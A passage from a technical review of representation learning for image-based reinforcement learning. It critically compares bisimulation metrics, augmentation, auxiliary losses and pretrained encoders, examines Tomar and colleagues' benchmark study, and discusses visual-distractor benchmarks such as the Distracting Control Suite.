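The choice of $\delta$ matters a great deal. A fixed formula may not fit the target distances, but a neural network that computes $\delta$ from the two representations can reduce the loss without any change to those representations. Roh and colleagues tested such a network on walker walk with the encoder frozen, and the loss still fell quickly. An agent trained with this flexible distance also performed much worse than one trained with ordinary SimSR. A falling auxiliary loss is therefore poor evidence that the encoder is learning.

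Their alternative gives the distance some freedom but ties it to the difference between the representations:

$$\delta(h,h')=\sqrt{(h-h')^\top G(h,h')\,(h-h')}$$

A small network produces the matrix $G$, which stretches some directions and shrinks others for each pair. If $h$ and $h'$ are nearly identical, no permitted $G$ can make them far apart, since Roh and colleagues also fix its overall scale. With a frozen encoder, this distance could reduce the loss only so far. These are the returns for a version of DBC with a deterministic transition model, averaged over five runs:

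| Task | Steps | DBC | DBC with PAMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 200,000 | 710 | 818 |
| Cheetah run | 1,000,000 | 350 | 524 |
| Finger spin | 150,000 | 630 | 860 |
| Hopper hop | 2,000,000 | 33 | 181 |

The methods in both columns use the same target distance, so two papers that each test "bisimulation" may be testing rather different methods. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet run a controlled comparison with stronger recent agents.

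### Data augmentation

Augmentation needs no extra loss. In RAD, the agent trains on altered copies of its images and otherwise learns as before. DrQ, the predecessor of DrQ-v2, makes two altered copies, $T_1x$ and $T_2x$, and averages over them, in the target as well as in the estimate:

$$y_t=r_t+\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}Q_{\bar\theta}\big(f(T_ix_{t+1}),a'_i\big)$$

$$L=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}\big(Q_\theta(f(T_ix_t),a_t)-y_t\big)^2$$

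The encoder and critic now have to give similar values to altered copies of the same image. The encoder can therefore drop whatever the alteration changes, but it has to keep whatever predicts the return. With random shifts, it can ignore exactly where things are on the screen. Shifts do little to make it drop the film, however, because a shifted image of a street still shows the same street. Replacing the background would help, but only if the designer knew which pixels were background.

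The method assumes that the alteration leaves the right action unchanged. In the toy image, even a one-pixel shift can violate this, because the lit pixel may land in the position that represented a neighbouring angle. Similarly, in Morihira and colleagues' tests, adding random shifts to their agent helped slightly on the 20 standard tasks but made it significantly worse on the tasks with tiny objects.

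Where the assumption holds, the benefit can be large. Oppliger and colleagues trained SAC and their own choice of algorithm to align crystals, and both learned much better with shifts than without. Shifts also help agents that learn by imitating demonstrations, where there are no bootstrapped targets to go wrong. Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* that shifts raised the success rate of an agent with a small convolutional encoder from 22% to 75% at turning a pen in a simulated hand, but made no clear difference on cheetah run.

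### Self-supervised losses against plain augmentation

Many agents use augmentation and an auxiliary loss together, so it is easy to credit the loss with gains that come from the altered images. Li and colleagues compared self-supervised losses in 2022 and found that they added little to augmentation. The losses included contrastive learning, reconstruction, inverse dynamics and prediction of the next representation or the reward. The main tests used six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten seeds per task and a limit of 100,000 steps.

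Of the 19 variants with a self-supervised loss, 11 failed to improve on SAC with plain random crops. Some did worse than SAC without any augmentation. No single loss beat RAD or DrQ, which only alter images. An automated search for the best mixture of losses found one marginally better than RAD but worse than DrQ, even though the search used the same six tasks.

On Atari, by contrast, augmentation lowered the overall score across seven games with 20 seeds each, and reconstruction was the only loss that brought a significant improvement. On a real robot arm that had to reach for an object, agents without augmentation failed to learn, and plain crops beat DrQ, CURL and the mixture of losses. On cheetah run, scores first rose and then fell as the crops became stronger.

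This was good evidence that auxiliary losses had received too much credit, at least in continuous control. It was less conclusive about what each loss could achieve, because Li and colleagues took most of their settings from CURL and used one learning rate for all the control tasks, which disadvantaged any loss that needed different settings. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) takes their result to mean that the difficulty is in coordinating the two kinds of learning as well as choosing the loss. It presents TD7, which learns joint embeddings of states and actions, as a response.

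Results from world models suggest the opposite. When Morihira and colleagues removed the decoder from Dreamer without replacing it, performance dropped sharply. DreamerPro, which has no decoder and relies on random shifts, dropped almost as much when they removed the shifts. The loss that Morihira and colleagues proposed didn't need shifts. A world model has to predict what happens next from its representation, and rewards alone seem to provide too little information to learn a good one. Li and colleagues tested only model-free agents, so these findings don't contradict theirs, but they do mean that the 2022 conclusion doesn't apply to every kind of agent.

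### Encoders pretrained on other images

The last option is to train the encoder before the agent takes its first step. Designers take a large network $g$ that has learned from photographs or videos, freeze it, and train only a small map on top:

$$h=W\,g(x)$$

What $g$ keeps depends on its own loss and data. CLIP learned from 400 million images with a contrastive loss that matches each image to its caption. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without captions. For the toy image, CLIP would probably preserve the busy street, because a caption would mention it. It might drop the angle, because no caption would mention which of ten pixels is lit, and then no choice of $W$ could recover it. Using a frozen encoder means assuming that the distinctions that mattered in its training data also matter for the task.

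Early studies often found that agents learned faster with frozen pretrained encoders than with encoders trained from scratch. Hansen and colleagues suspected that the comparison was unfair because the encoders trained from scratch had no augmentation. When they added random shifts, a small encoder trained from scratch was competitive. It reached 75% on the pen task, against 81% for the best of three pretrained encoders, and 51% against 48% on a related task in which the hand moves a ball. Picking the best of three for each task favours pretraining, if anything.

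Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the question to agents with world models. They tested frozen encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, in DreamerV3 on ten tasks, with a smaller selection in TD-MPC2. Learning from scratch was at least as fast in most cases, and it usually did better when colours, sizes or objects changed after training. Autoencoders pretrained on images from the tasks themselves did no better, so a mismatch between photographs and simulated robots can't fully explain the result.

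Schneider and colleagues looked for the cause in the world models. Across encoders, better performance correlated with smaller errors in predicting rewards (−0.66), but only weakly with smaller errors in predicting the next state (−0.22). They suggest that pretraining discards or tangles up the information that determines the reward. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on correlations, and they measured the errors on a single pendulum task.

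A year later, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) argued in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the changes Schneider and colleagues tested had been too mild, since the agents had already seen changes of the same kind in training. They trained DreamerV3 to pick up objects from a table and to drive on a motorway, using CLIP or DINOv2 either frozen, with the last quarter of the layers trainable, or fully trainable. Like Schneider and colleagues, they found no gain in learning speed, and the encoder trained from scratch still did best with new objects in new places.

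The researchers then changed the table's wood texture, which had been the same throughout training. The agent trained from scratch did worse than one acting at random, and tended to turn its camera away from the table. The agent with the partly trainable DINOv2 encoder lost only 28% of its return. In driving, bad weather and darkness reduced return by 87% for the agent trained from scratch and by 33% for the one with the frozen DINOv2 encoder. Fully trainable encoders also failed under the hardest changes, apparently because they had lost much of what they had learned from photographs. Each setting had only three seeds, but these gaps are very large.

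Jones and colleagues also suggest that pretraining didn't speed up learning because the encoder learns quickly even from scratch. In the driving task, the reconstruction loss levelled off within 25,000 steps for every encoder, including the one trained from scratch, while the dynamics model needed about 150,000.

Freezing the encoder also helps world models because an encoder that can't change can't collapse to a constant output. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) describes DINO-WM as training only a predictor, whose target is the frozen DINOv2 embedding of the next frame. That target still includes irrelevant detail, such as the street. To remove it, *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a small encoder on top of the frozen pretrained features and trains it with a bisimulation loss.

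Which pretrained encoder works best can depend on how the agent uses it. *DINO-WAM* (2026) predicts future image features while it learns robot actions, and compares three encoders on the LIBERO manipulation tasks. In one version, DINOv2 led with a success rate of 97.6%, against 95.0% for SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. In another version, which generates the features and actions jointly, DINOv2 had 95.7% and SigLIP 95.8%.

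## A controlled comparison of the methods by Tomar and colleagues

The papers that introduced these objectives mostly tested them on different tasks and in different agents, so their published scores don't show which objective produces the best encoder. Tomar and colleagues compared many of the objectives using one deliberately simple agent. Their roughly 1,500 training runs took about four years of GPU time in total.

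Tomar and colleagues released the work as a preprint in 2021 and published it in the journal TMLR in 2023. In the 2021 abstract, they present a simple baseline "that can learn meaningful representations", but in the 2023 abstract they only "start by exploring" it. Their conclusion about reward density, planning horizon and distractors is worded the same in both. The settings and scores below come from the preprint.

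### The baseline

The baseline is SAC with two auxiliary losses. It uses SAC-AE's encoder, with the usual 84-by-84 frames and a 50-entry representation $h_t$, but no decoder. A transition network $g$ predicts the next representation from the current one and the action, and a second network $R$ predicts the reward from that prediction:

$$\hat h_{t+1}=g(h_t,a_t)$$

$$L_{\text{aux}}=\mathbb E\Big[\lVert h_{t+1}-\hat h_{t+1}\rVert^2+\big(r_t-R(\hat h_{t+1})\big)^2\Big]$$

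So the baseline combines self-prediction with reward prediction. The two terms have equal weight, so their balance needs no tuning. Both losses train the encoder together with the critic's loss, but the actor's gradient does not reach it. Because $R$ receives the predicted representation, the reward error passes back through $g$ before it reaches the encoder. Attaching both networks directly to the encoder worked about equally well.

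The main test used six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: cartpole swing-up, cheetah run, finger spin, hopper hop, reacher easy and walker walk. Tomar and colleagues played videos of people driving cars behind the robot, with the frames in their original order. The background videos played in both training and evaluation, but were not necessarily the same ones. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the results were averaged over five runs.

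The baseline averaged 0.42 across the six tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. It did almost as well with the videos as without them, and it beat plain SAC in both conditions.

### Removing one part at a time

Without reward prediction, the representation collapsed and performance fell sharply. Self-prediction alone did worse than no auxiliary loss, since an agent with neither loss still learned something. The critic's loss still carried information about rewards, but evidently not enough to prevent the collapse. Tomar and colleagues suggest that the critic's estimates are too noisy early in training when the image contains a video.

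The missing reward predictor may not be the only cause of the collapse. As printed, the baseline's loss has no stop-gradient on the target $h_{t+1}$, although the preprint marks one in its formulas for CURL and DBC. If the code matches the formula, Ni and colleagues' later analysis would lead us to expect the collapse, and a stop-gradient might have prevented it without a reward predictor. But reward prediction seems to do more than prevent collapse. When Tomar and colleagues used a contrastive version of the transition loss, which also guards against collapse, the agent without reward prediction still did far worse than the one with it.

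Removing transition prediction instead caused only a slight drop in performance on most tasks, with the largest drop on cartpole. Reward prediction alone would let the encoder discard too much information, but here the critic's loss probably made the encoder keep enough, since the critic has to predict rewards much further ahead.

Scores also fell significantly when the reward predictor was a linear map instead of a small neural network, though the representation didn't collapse. Tomar and colleagues suspect that a linear map pushes the encoder to keep only what predicts the reward. But they didn't measure what the representations contained, and a linear map may simply predict the reward less well.

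Another variant trained the transition network to predict value. Instead of matching the next representation, $g$ had to produce one to which the critic assigned the same value:

$$L_{\text{value}}=\mathbb E\Big[\big(V(h_{t+1})-V(\hat h_{t+1})\big)^2\Big]$$

with a stop-gradient on the first term. In theory this is attractive because the value covers many future rewards and ignores everything else. In practice Tomar and colleagues got an average of 0.36 with this loss plus reward prediction, and 0.23 with this loss alone, compared with the baseline's 0.42. They blame noisy value estimates. Predicting several steps ahead with a recurrent model didn't help either, and the longer the prediction, the worse the agent did on all six tasks.

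These ablations are the most carefully controlled part of the study, because the agent, tasks and budget stay the same while one component changes. But they all start from the same baseline, so a loss that fails here might work in an agent built around it.

### Bisimulation and contrastive losses

DBC predicts rewards and transitions, and adds a bisimulation metric. The baseline beat it, which Tomar and colleagues interpret as evidence that the agent does better without the metric. But the metric is only one of several differences in this comparison. Tomar and colleagues took DBC's scores from its original publication, and DBC's transition model outputs a probability distribution while the baseline's outputs a single prediction.

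Luo and colleagues later ran a fairer version of this comparison, with five metric-learning methods in a common codebase. Their study includes DeepMDP, which was surprisingly strong and which adds reward prediction and self-prediction to SAC much as the baseline does. To see how well the metric loss filtered out noise, they trained the encoder on that loss alone and found only a marginal benefit. But the best method on their image-based tasks was RAP, which learns a metric. So the baseline's two losses seem to account for much of what DBC achieves, but it would be too strong to say that adding a metric hurts.

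To test contrastive learning, Tomar and colleagues replaced the baseline's transition loss with InfoNCE and kept everything else the same, and scores fell. They also tried the loss from SPR, which compares predicted and actual representations by the angle between them. This loss made little or no difference on the control tasks, although SPR was the best agent in their Atari experiments.

CURL also did poorly with the videos. PI-SAC, another agent with a contrastive loss, did significantly better on the same tasks, so a low score for CURL is weak evidence against contrastive learning in general.

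### Is cropping good only because the robot is in the middle?

RAD, which relies on augmentation alone, was the strongest competitor. It outperformed the baseline on all six tasks with random crops, but performed only about as well as the baseline with flips or rotations. Adding crops to the baseline made it perform as well as RAD, so the baseline's two auxiliary losses gave no advantage once the agent had crops. The losses still helped when the agent used flips instead.

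Tomar and colleagues think crops succeed because the camera keeps the robot in the centre of the image. Cropping the edges therefore removes background but never the robot. In their view, this is almost the same as having no distractors.

That claim seems too strong. The agent takes a random window of 84 by 84 pixels from an image of 100 by 100, which keeps 71% of the pixels. Every window includes the middle 68 by 68 pixels, which still show the video around the robot. Cropping also shifts the image slightly, which helped in Cetin and colleagues' experiments even without a video to remove.

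Tomar and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the camera. In one version they moved the robot off-centre, and in another they zoomed out, so that more background remained after cropping. The averages below cover two tasks, cheetah run and walker walk, after 500,000 steps:

| Camera | RAD with crops | RAD with flips |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.34 ± 0.14 | 0.27 ± 0.08 |
| Robot off-centre | 0.30 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.07 |
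| Zoomed out | 0.23 ± 0.10 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |

Tomar and colleagues call the drop for crops drastic, but moving the robot off-centre lowered the score by only 0.04. The uncertainty in that difference is larger than the difference itself, at about 0.16 if the margins are standard errors and about 0.07 if they are standard deviations over five runs.

Zooming out lowered the score more, by about a third, and Tomar and colleagues also report a drop with this camera in a test on all six tasks. But zooming out makes the robot smaller, so the agent has fewer pixels from which to work out its pose. That would hurt any agent, and the score with flips also fell, from 0.27 to 0.23. The results fit the idea that crops depend on a well-placed camera, but they don't show that most of the benefit of crops comes from the camera's placement.

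### Reconstruction with and without videos

Without videos playing behind the robot, Dreamer performed so well that Tomar and colleagues treat its scores as the upper limit. With videos, it failed completely on some tasks and did worse than the baseline on most. In this reversal, the clearest in the study, the background determines whether the agent that redraws the image looks better or worse than the agent that doesn't.

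Dreamer differs from the baseline in much more than reconstruction, since it also trains inside its world model. Tomar and colleagues therefore added reconstruction to the baseline itself, in two versions. Reconstructing the full image, including the video, lowered scores. Reconstructing only the robot on a black background worked much better, about as well as RAD with crops, although it still failed on reacher easy. Only the target image differs between the two versions, so the harm must come largely from reconstructing the video.

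The robot-only version isn't a practical method, because the simulator has to supply an image without the background. In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (TIA), Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) aimed for a similar result without that help by giving Dreamer two world models that jointly redraw the image. One must predict the reward, and the other is penalised during training for containing information about the reward. Ideally, the first model represents the robot and the second represents the video. Only the first guides the agent's actions.

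In Tomar and colleagues' comparison, TIA did moderately better than Dreamer with videos but considerably worse than the baseline. Tomar and colleagues copied TIA's scores from Fu and colleagues' original paper, which used images of 64 by 64 pixels, while the baseline received 84 by 84. Such differences may explain some of the baseline's lead.

Videos still did damage in a comparison that didn't rely on copied scores. Fu and colleagues also trained Dreamer on cheetah run with world models of half, normal and double size. On a plain background, size hardly mattered. With a video, all three did much worse, but the larger models did better than the smaller ones. This suggests that Dreamer uses much of its capacity to model the video, and that a larger model has more left for the robot.

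### One task with a sparse reward

All six main tasks have dense rewards. To test the methods when rewards are rare, Tomar and colleagues used ball-in-cup catch. The agent swings a cup to catch a ball attached to it by a string, and earns a reward only while the ball is in the cup.

The baseline should struggle here. Until the agent first catches the ball, every reward is zero, so a constant representation minimizes both auxiliary losses.

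Reconstruction still trains the encoder to tell images apart when their rewards are the same. Tomar and colleagues found that reconstructing only the robot was enough for robust performance with a video in the background. They therefore argue that sparse rewards call for reconstruction, provided that the agent reconstructs only the relevant parts of the image. How an agent could identify those parts by itself is still an open question, and they cite TIA's results on this same task as a sign of how hard it is.

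The argument convincingly describes how the baseline can fail, but a single task can't establish a general rule about sparse rewards. Ball-in-cup also differs from the other tasks in other ways, such as requiring the agent to follow a small ball that moves separately from the cup. Redrawing the image without the video would help the agent see the ball no matter how often it earned a reward. A better test would keep the same body and camera and change only how often the agent receives a reward.

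### Atari 100K

Tomar and colleagues then compared agents on 25 of the 26 Atari 100K games, with five runs each. They added their two losses to DER, a version of Rainbow tuned for small interaction budgets. The resulting agent performed about as well as DER alone, so the losses did little here, although they had helped SAC on the control tasks even without videos.

SPR and DrQ performed best across all 25 games. SPR adds self-prediction and augmentation to DER. DrQ adds augmentation to OTR, another tuned agent. Tomar and colleagues then looked only at the seven games that an earlier classification lists under dense rewards: Alien, Amidar, Bank Heist, Frostbite, Hero, Ms Pacman and Qbert. SPR and DrQ's lead over DER shrank drastically on these games.

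The scores for individual games make it possible to check where the lead went. This table counts the games in which one agent had the higher average score:

| Comparison | Seven dense-reward games | Other 18 games |
|---|---|---|
| SPR above DER | 5 | 16 |
| DrQ above DER | 2 | 11 |
| DrQ above OTR | 4 | 12 |
| SPR without augmentation above DER | 5 | 10 |
| DER with the two auxiliary losses above plain DER | 2 | 9 |

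SPR still won most of the dense-reward games, but this group leaves out a few games that it won by very large margins, such as Up N Down, where it scored 28,139 against DER's 2,877, and Boxing, where it scored 35.8 against 0.2. Such results strongly affect a mean over all games.

DrQ did worse against DER, winning only two of the seven dense-reward games. But DrQ is built on OTR, so this comparison mixes the effect of augmentation with the difference between OTR and DER. Against OTR, DrQ won 57% of the dense-reward games and 67% of the others. With only seven dense-reward games, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

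The split between the seven games and the other 18 also doesn't separate dense rewards from sparse ones, because only two of the 18, Freeway and Private Eye, are classified as sparse. The remaining 16 fall under "human optimal" or "score exploit", and Tomar and colleagues themselves label this group "Dense+". The results do show that the choice of games can change how large an agent's lead appears.

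Tomar and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the leading agents' components in two further experiments. Without augmentation, SPR's average score fell to about the level of DER's, so self-prediction alone helped little. They also left out dropout, which the original SPR paper used in its version without augmentation, so their scores differ from that paper's.

They also added DrQ's augmentation directly to DER. The resulting agent had a lower average than every other agent, and they conclude that augmentation can fail when the critic predicts a distribution of returns, as DER's does, instead of the mean. This explanation doesn't fit SPR, which is also built on DER and had the best results with augmentation. Augmentation lowered DER's score on Hero from 6,857 to 339, but it improved DER's scores in seven games and gave it the highest Pong score of all eight agents. A setting that doesn't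 suit DER seems at least as likely a cause of the low average as the distribution.

### The eight categories

Tomar and colleagues sorted their results into eight categories and compared the methods separately in each. Augmentation counts as a property of the benchmark here because it changes the images the agent learns from.

| Environment | Reward | Video | Augmentation | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
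| Atari | Dense | No | None | 7 |
| Atari | Dense | No | Shifts and intensity changes | 7 |
| Atari | Dense+ | No | None | 16 |
| Control Suite | Dense | Yes | None | 6 |
| Control Suite | Dense | Yes | Crops | 6 |
| Control Suite | Dense | Yes | Flips | 6 |
| Control Suite | Sparse | Yes | None | 1 |
| Control Suite | Dense | No | None | 5 |

The ranking of the methods changes from category to category, and Tomar and colleagues conclude that an average over all categories is highly uninformative. They argue that researchers should claim that one algorithm beats another on problems with stated properties, such as "dense reward, short horizon problems", rather than on a whole benchmark.

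The categories are not consistent enough to support this conclusion. Each method in the comparison is a family of algorithms, represented by whichever performed best, so the representative can change from one group of tasks to another. For example, self-prediction without contrastive learning is represented by SPR without augmentation on the dense-reward Atari games, but by full SPR on the Dense+ games. If this family looks better on the second group, the cause may be the augmentation rather than the reward. Similarly, reconstruction is represented by TIA on the control tasks with videos and by Dreamer on those without.

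Bisimulation appears in only two of the eight categories, and with flips, only RAD is compared with the baseline. Dreamer's Atari scores come after a million steps, ten times as many as for the other agents. The control tasks without videos leave out hopper hop, so the comparison with and without videos doesn't cover quite the same tasks.

No category isolates the task horizon, although both abstracts list it among the properties that matter. The only horizon that Tomar and colleagues varied was the number of steps the baseline's model predicts ahead, which is a setting of the agent. A task can require planning far ahead however many steps the model predicts, and none of the experiments compares tasks that differ mainly in how far ahead they require planning.

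The evidence is strongest for videos. Dreamer does very well without them and badly with them, and the reconstruction experiments within the baseline point to the same cause. The evidence for reward density consists of a plausible mechanism, one control task, and an Atari result that mostly concerns other differences between games. The Atari and control results show that a pair of losses can help in one suite and do little in another. But the suites also differ in their actions, images, base agents and budgets, so it is impossible to tell which difference is responsible.

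Despite these weaknesses, the criticism of benchmark averages largely holds, because an average can mislead even if nobody knows which property makes the rankings change. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also complain that researchers often tailor algorithms to specific benchmarks, but they respond by looking for one algorithm that works across many.

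More immediately, the rankings may not be stable even when the properties stay the same. Luo and colleagues point out that this study and another evaluation from 2022 report inconsistent results for the same algorithms. In their own experiments, greyscale videos made the tasks only a little harder.

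## Visual distractions as a benchmark property

Tomar and colleagues classified their benchmarks by whether a video played in the background, which leaves out much of what makes a distractor hard to ignore. Even tests with the same name can differ. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) changes the background, the camera and the colours of objects. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, report scores on "Distracting Control", but describe their version as 2,000 greyscale frames of driving footage shown behind the robot.

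### How distractors differ

The most obvious difference is motion, but even "static" is ambiguous. In their still-image tests, Luo and colleagues keep one picture behind the robot for a whole training run, while Stone and colleagues select a new picture for every episode in their static setting. With one permanent picture, nothing irrelevant changes during training, so unless researchers test on a different picture, they mostly measure whether a busy background makes the robot harder to see.

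A distraction's predictability matters most for agents that learn by prediction. The StarWM tests vary only this property, by playing the same clip either in order or shuffled.

Some distractors, such as a robot's own shadow, respond to the agent's actions. The exogenous block MDP excludes these by definition. An inverse dynamics loss lets the encoder discard a background film, but a shadow contains information about the agent's action, so the same loss encourages the encoder to keep it.

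A distractor can also resemble the target. If the film behind the cheetah shows another cheetah running, the agent can't tell the two apart by shape or colour and has to work out which body responds to its actions. Distractors that block the view are a different problem, which CF-JEPA can't handle.

Finally, the backgrounds at test time may be new or already seen in training. An encoder can learn to ignore four particular videos without learning to ignore videos in general. *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents that learn from recorded behaviour, always uses new distractors at test time.

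The main tests in this section combine these properties as follows:

| Test | What changes | Predictable | Responds to actions | New at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One still image | Nothing during a run | Fully | No | In a separate test |
| Film in order | Background, every step | Largely | No | In a separate test |
| Pixel noise | Every background pixel, every step | No | No | New noise of the same kind |
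| Distracting Control Suite, static | Background, camera and colours, every episode | Fully within an episode | No | Backgrounds only, in a separate test |
| Distracting Control Suite, dynamic | Background, camera and colours, every step | Largely | No | Backgrounds only, in a separate test |
| DMC-VB, dynamic | Background, camera and colours, every step | Largely | No | Yes |
| Action-driven grids | Background, every step | Fully | Yes | No |

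### Camera, colour and background together

The Distracting Control Suite changes the images in the DeepMind Control Suite but not the physics or rewards. A severity $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets how far the camera and colours may vary. The camera can swing by up to $90\beta$ degrees in each direction, and its distance from the robot ranges from $1-0.5\beta$ to $1+1.5\beta$ times the usual distance. Each colour channel can shift by up to $\beta$. The easy benchmark uses $\beta=0.1$ and four background videos, and the medium one uses $\beta=0.2$ and eight videos. On medium, the camera can swing by up to 18 degrees in each direction and move up to 30% further away.

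Stone and colleagues also ran a blind control, with the camera turned backwards so that the robot was never in the picture. An agent can earn some reward by repeating movements that don't require sight, so the blind score is a more useful baseline than zero for judging whether an agent uses the image.

They tested SAC and QT-Opt, an algorithm from robotics that has no actor. It samples candidate actions, asks the critic to rate them, and searches further around the best ones. Both algorithms used random crops, either as in RAD or as in DrQ. These are the average scores over six tasks after 500,000 steps:

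| Method | No distractors | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC with DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
| QT-Opt with RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt with DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

Without distractors, the four methods score similarly. On the easy benchmark, each loses more than half its score, and QT-Opt with RAD is clearly ahead of both versions of SAC. A researcher who had tested only on plain backgrounds would have had no reason to prefer QT-Opt. The cause of its lead is less clear, because all methods kept their published settings. SAC's had been tuned on plain images for DrQ, while QT-Opt's had been tuned only on state vectors. SAC may simply have done worse because its settings suited plain images too well.

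On the medium dynamic benchmark, the methods barely beat the blind control, and SAC scores 86 without crops, almost the same as with them. The benchmark is too hard to rank the methods by how well they filter an image, because none of them has learned to use the image much.

The three distractors also lower performance more in combination than their separate effects predict. With mild distractors tested one at a time, QT-Opt with RAD kept 80% of its score under camera movement, 97% under colour changes and 87% under background videos. If the effects were independent, it would keep $0.80\times0.97\times0.87\approx68\%$ with all three, but it kept only 42%. At medium severity, the same calculation predicts 39%, but the method kept only 13%. Researchers therefore can't predict how a method will perform in a cluttered scene by testing each distractor separately.

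Camera movement differs from the other distractions in that an encoder can't just discard it, as it can a background video. The same pose looks different from the side and from slightly above, so the encoder has to correct for the camera angle. Some of the lost score may also come from the robot appearing smaller in the image, as in Tomar and colleagues' zoomed-out test.

A moving distractor can be easier to handle than a still one. When Stone and colleagues trained agents with only camera changes or only background changes, the agents scored higher if the distractor moved, possibly because they saw more variations during training. In the easy combined benchmark, the effect of motion depended on the task. QT-Opt with RAD scored 711 on finger spin with still distractors and 393 with moving ones, but on reacher it scored 181 with still distractors and 428 with moving ones.

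### Six backgrounds on fourteen tasks

Luo and colleagues changed only the background, but did so on 14 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They used a clean background, greyscale and colour photographs, greyscale and colour videos, and Gaussian noise drawn afresh for every background pixel at every step. The videos showed people driving. All seven methods build on SAC, and each trained for about two million steps, with five runs per task. Averaging the published scores for the individual tasks gives these results for five of the methods:

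| Method | Clean | Greyscale video | Colour video | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| MICo | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
| RAP | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |
| SimSR | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |

MICo, RAP and SimSR use a metric loss, with or without other losses, while SAC and DeepMDP don't. RAP scores highest with the clean background and with noise, and MICo scores highest with colour videos. Greyscale video, the distractor used in most earlier papers on metric learning, lowers SAC's score by only 21 points. Luo and colleagues conclude that it adds little difficulty.

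That holds for the average, but not for every task. On cheetah run, greyscale video lowered SAC's score from 577 to 360, and MICo and RAP lost similar shares of their scores. The average loss is smaller partly because several tasks, such as balancing a pole that starts upright, are easy with almost any background. It is also reduced by one erratic task, point mass, where the agent pushes a dot to a target. SAC scored 327 there on the clean background and 884 with greyscale video, but the 95% interval on the clean score is plus or minus 556, so the gain is probably luck. Without point mass, SAC's average loss from greyscale video rises from 21 points to 66.

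With colour videos, RAP's scores also fall unevenly across tasks. More than half of the drop comes from point mass, where the score falls from 714 to 29, and a cartpole task with sparse rewards, where it falls from 731 to 12. On reacher, RAP scored 960 with colour videos, while no other method scored above 300.

Pixel noise was the hardest background, which surprised Luo and colleagues, who leave the explanation to future work. The size of the target probably matters. In point mass, the background covers 99.7% of the image, so only about 21 pixels in an 84 by 84 frame show anything relevant. With noise around those pixels, five of the seven methods scored below 6 out of 1,000. With noise behind the cheetah, which covers about 325 pixels, SAC still scored 307. But size can't be the whole explanation, because SAC scored 888 on point mass when the background was a colour video. A small dot can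 stand out against a video because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, a regularity that noise removes.

All of these scores come from agents trained and tested with the same kind of background. Luo and colleagues also tested them on new pictures and videos. With greyscale videos, even plain SAC scored only slightly lower, so success in that test is weak evidence that a special loss helped. New colour videos were considerably harder. Every method struggled with new photographs, which were among the worst distractors at test time even though a still image can be the mildest during training. This makes sense because each agent had trained with only one photograph.

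Stone and colleagues found that as they added training videos, scores on those videos fell, while scores on new videos rose and then levelled off.

### The denoising factor

A return doesn't reveal whether the encoder removed the background or the later networks learned to work around it. Luo and colleagues therefore measure the encoder directly. They take an image $x$ and make a positive example $x_+$, which shows the same robot state in front of a different background. A negative example $x_-$ is an image drawn at random from the agent's experience. They then average the distances between the representations:

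$$\mathrm{Pos}=\mathbb E\big[d(f(x),f(x_+))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Neg}=\mathbb E\big[d(f(x),f(x_-))\big]$$

The denoising factor compares the two:

$$\mathrm{DF}=\frac{\mathrm{Neg}-\mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg}+\mathrm{Pos}}$$

If changing the background moves the representation by 1 on average, and switching to a random image moves it by 3, the factor is $(3-1)/(3+1)=0.5$. The factor is 1 for an encoder that ignores the background completely ($\mathrm{Pos}=0$), and about 0 for one whose representation changes as much with a new background as with a new robot state.

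However, an encoder can get a perfect score even if it discards information the agent needs, because the measure only detects irrelevant information that remains. In the toy example with the rotating joint, an encoder that stores only whether the joint points at pixel 6 has a denoising factor of 1, although the agent couldn't act well on that alone.

The factor also depends on which states the agent visits, so comparing it across agents that gathered different data is unfair. Luo and colleagues avoided this by having one SAC agent collect the data while a separate encoder learned from a single loss. They ran the main version of this experiment on six tasks with noisy state vectors. Metric losses removed some of the noise, but self-prediction alone removed more, and adding a metric loss to it generally didn't help.

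This is disappointing because bisimulation's original metric assigns a distance of zero to two images that differ only in the background. But the practical versions that depend on the current policy guarantee this only if the policy ignores the background. Suppose two actions are equally good in the long run but earn different immediate rewards, and the policy picks one when the background shows a bus and the other when it shows a tree. The metric then gives the two images a nonzero distance, even though the policy is optimal.

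### Backgrounds that follow the agent's actions

Hutson and colleagues built a background that the agent can predict perfectly but has no use for. They made 2,500 pictures, each a 16-by-16 grid of randomly coloured squares. The picture at each step depends only on the time elapsed in the episode, which has 625 possible values, and on which of four ranges the first component of the last action falls into.

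They compared six agents on cheetah run and on hopper stand, where a one-legged robot has to stay upright. DrQ-v2 has no world model. The others do, and three of them, DreamerPro, TIA and Denoised MDP, were designed to resist distractors. Denoised MDP tries to separate what the agent can control, and what affects the reward, from everything else. The sixth agent, policy-shaped prediction (PSP), is their own. The scores for cheetah run are averages over three runs:

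| Agent | Plain background | Greyscale video | Action-driven grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 736 | 364 | 565 |
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 244 | 158 |
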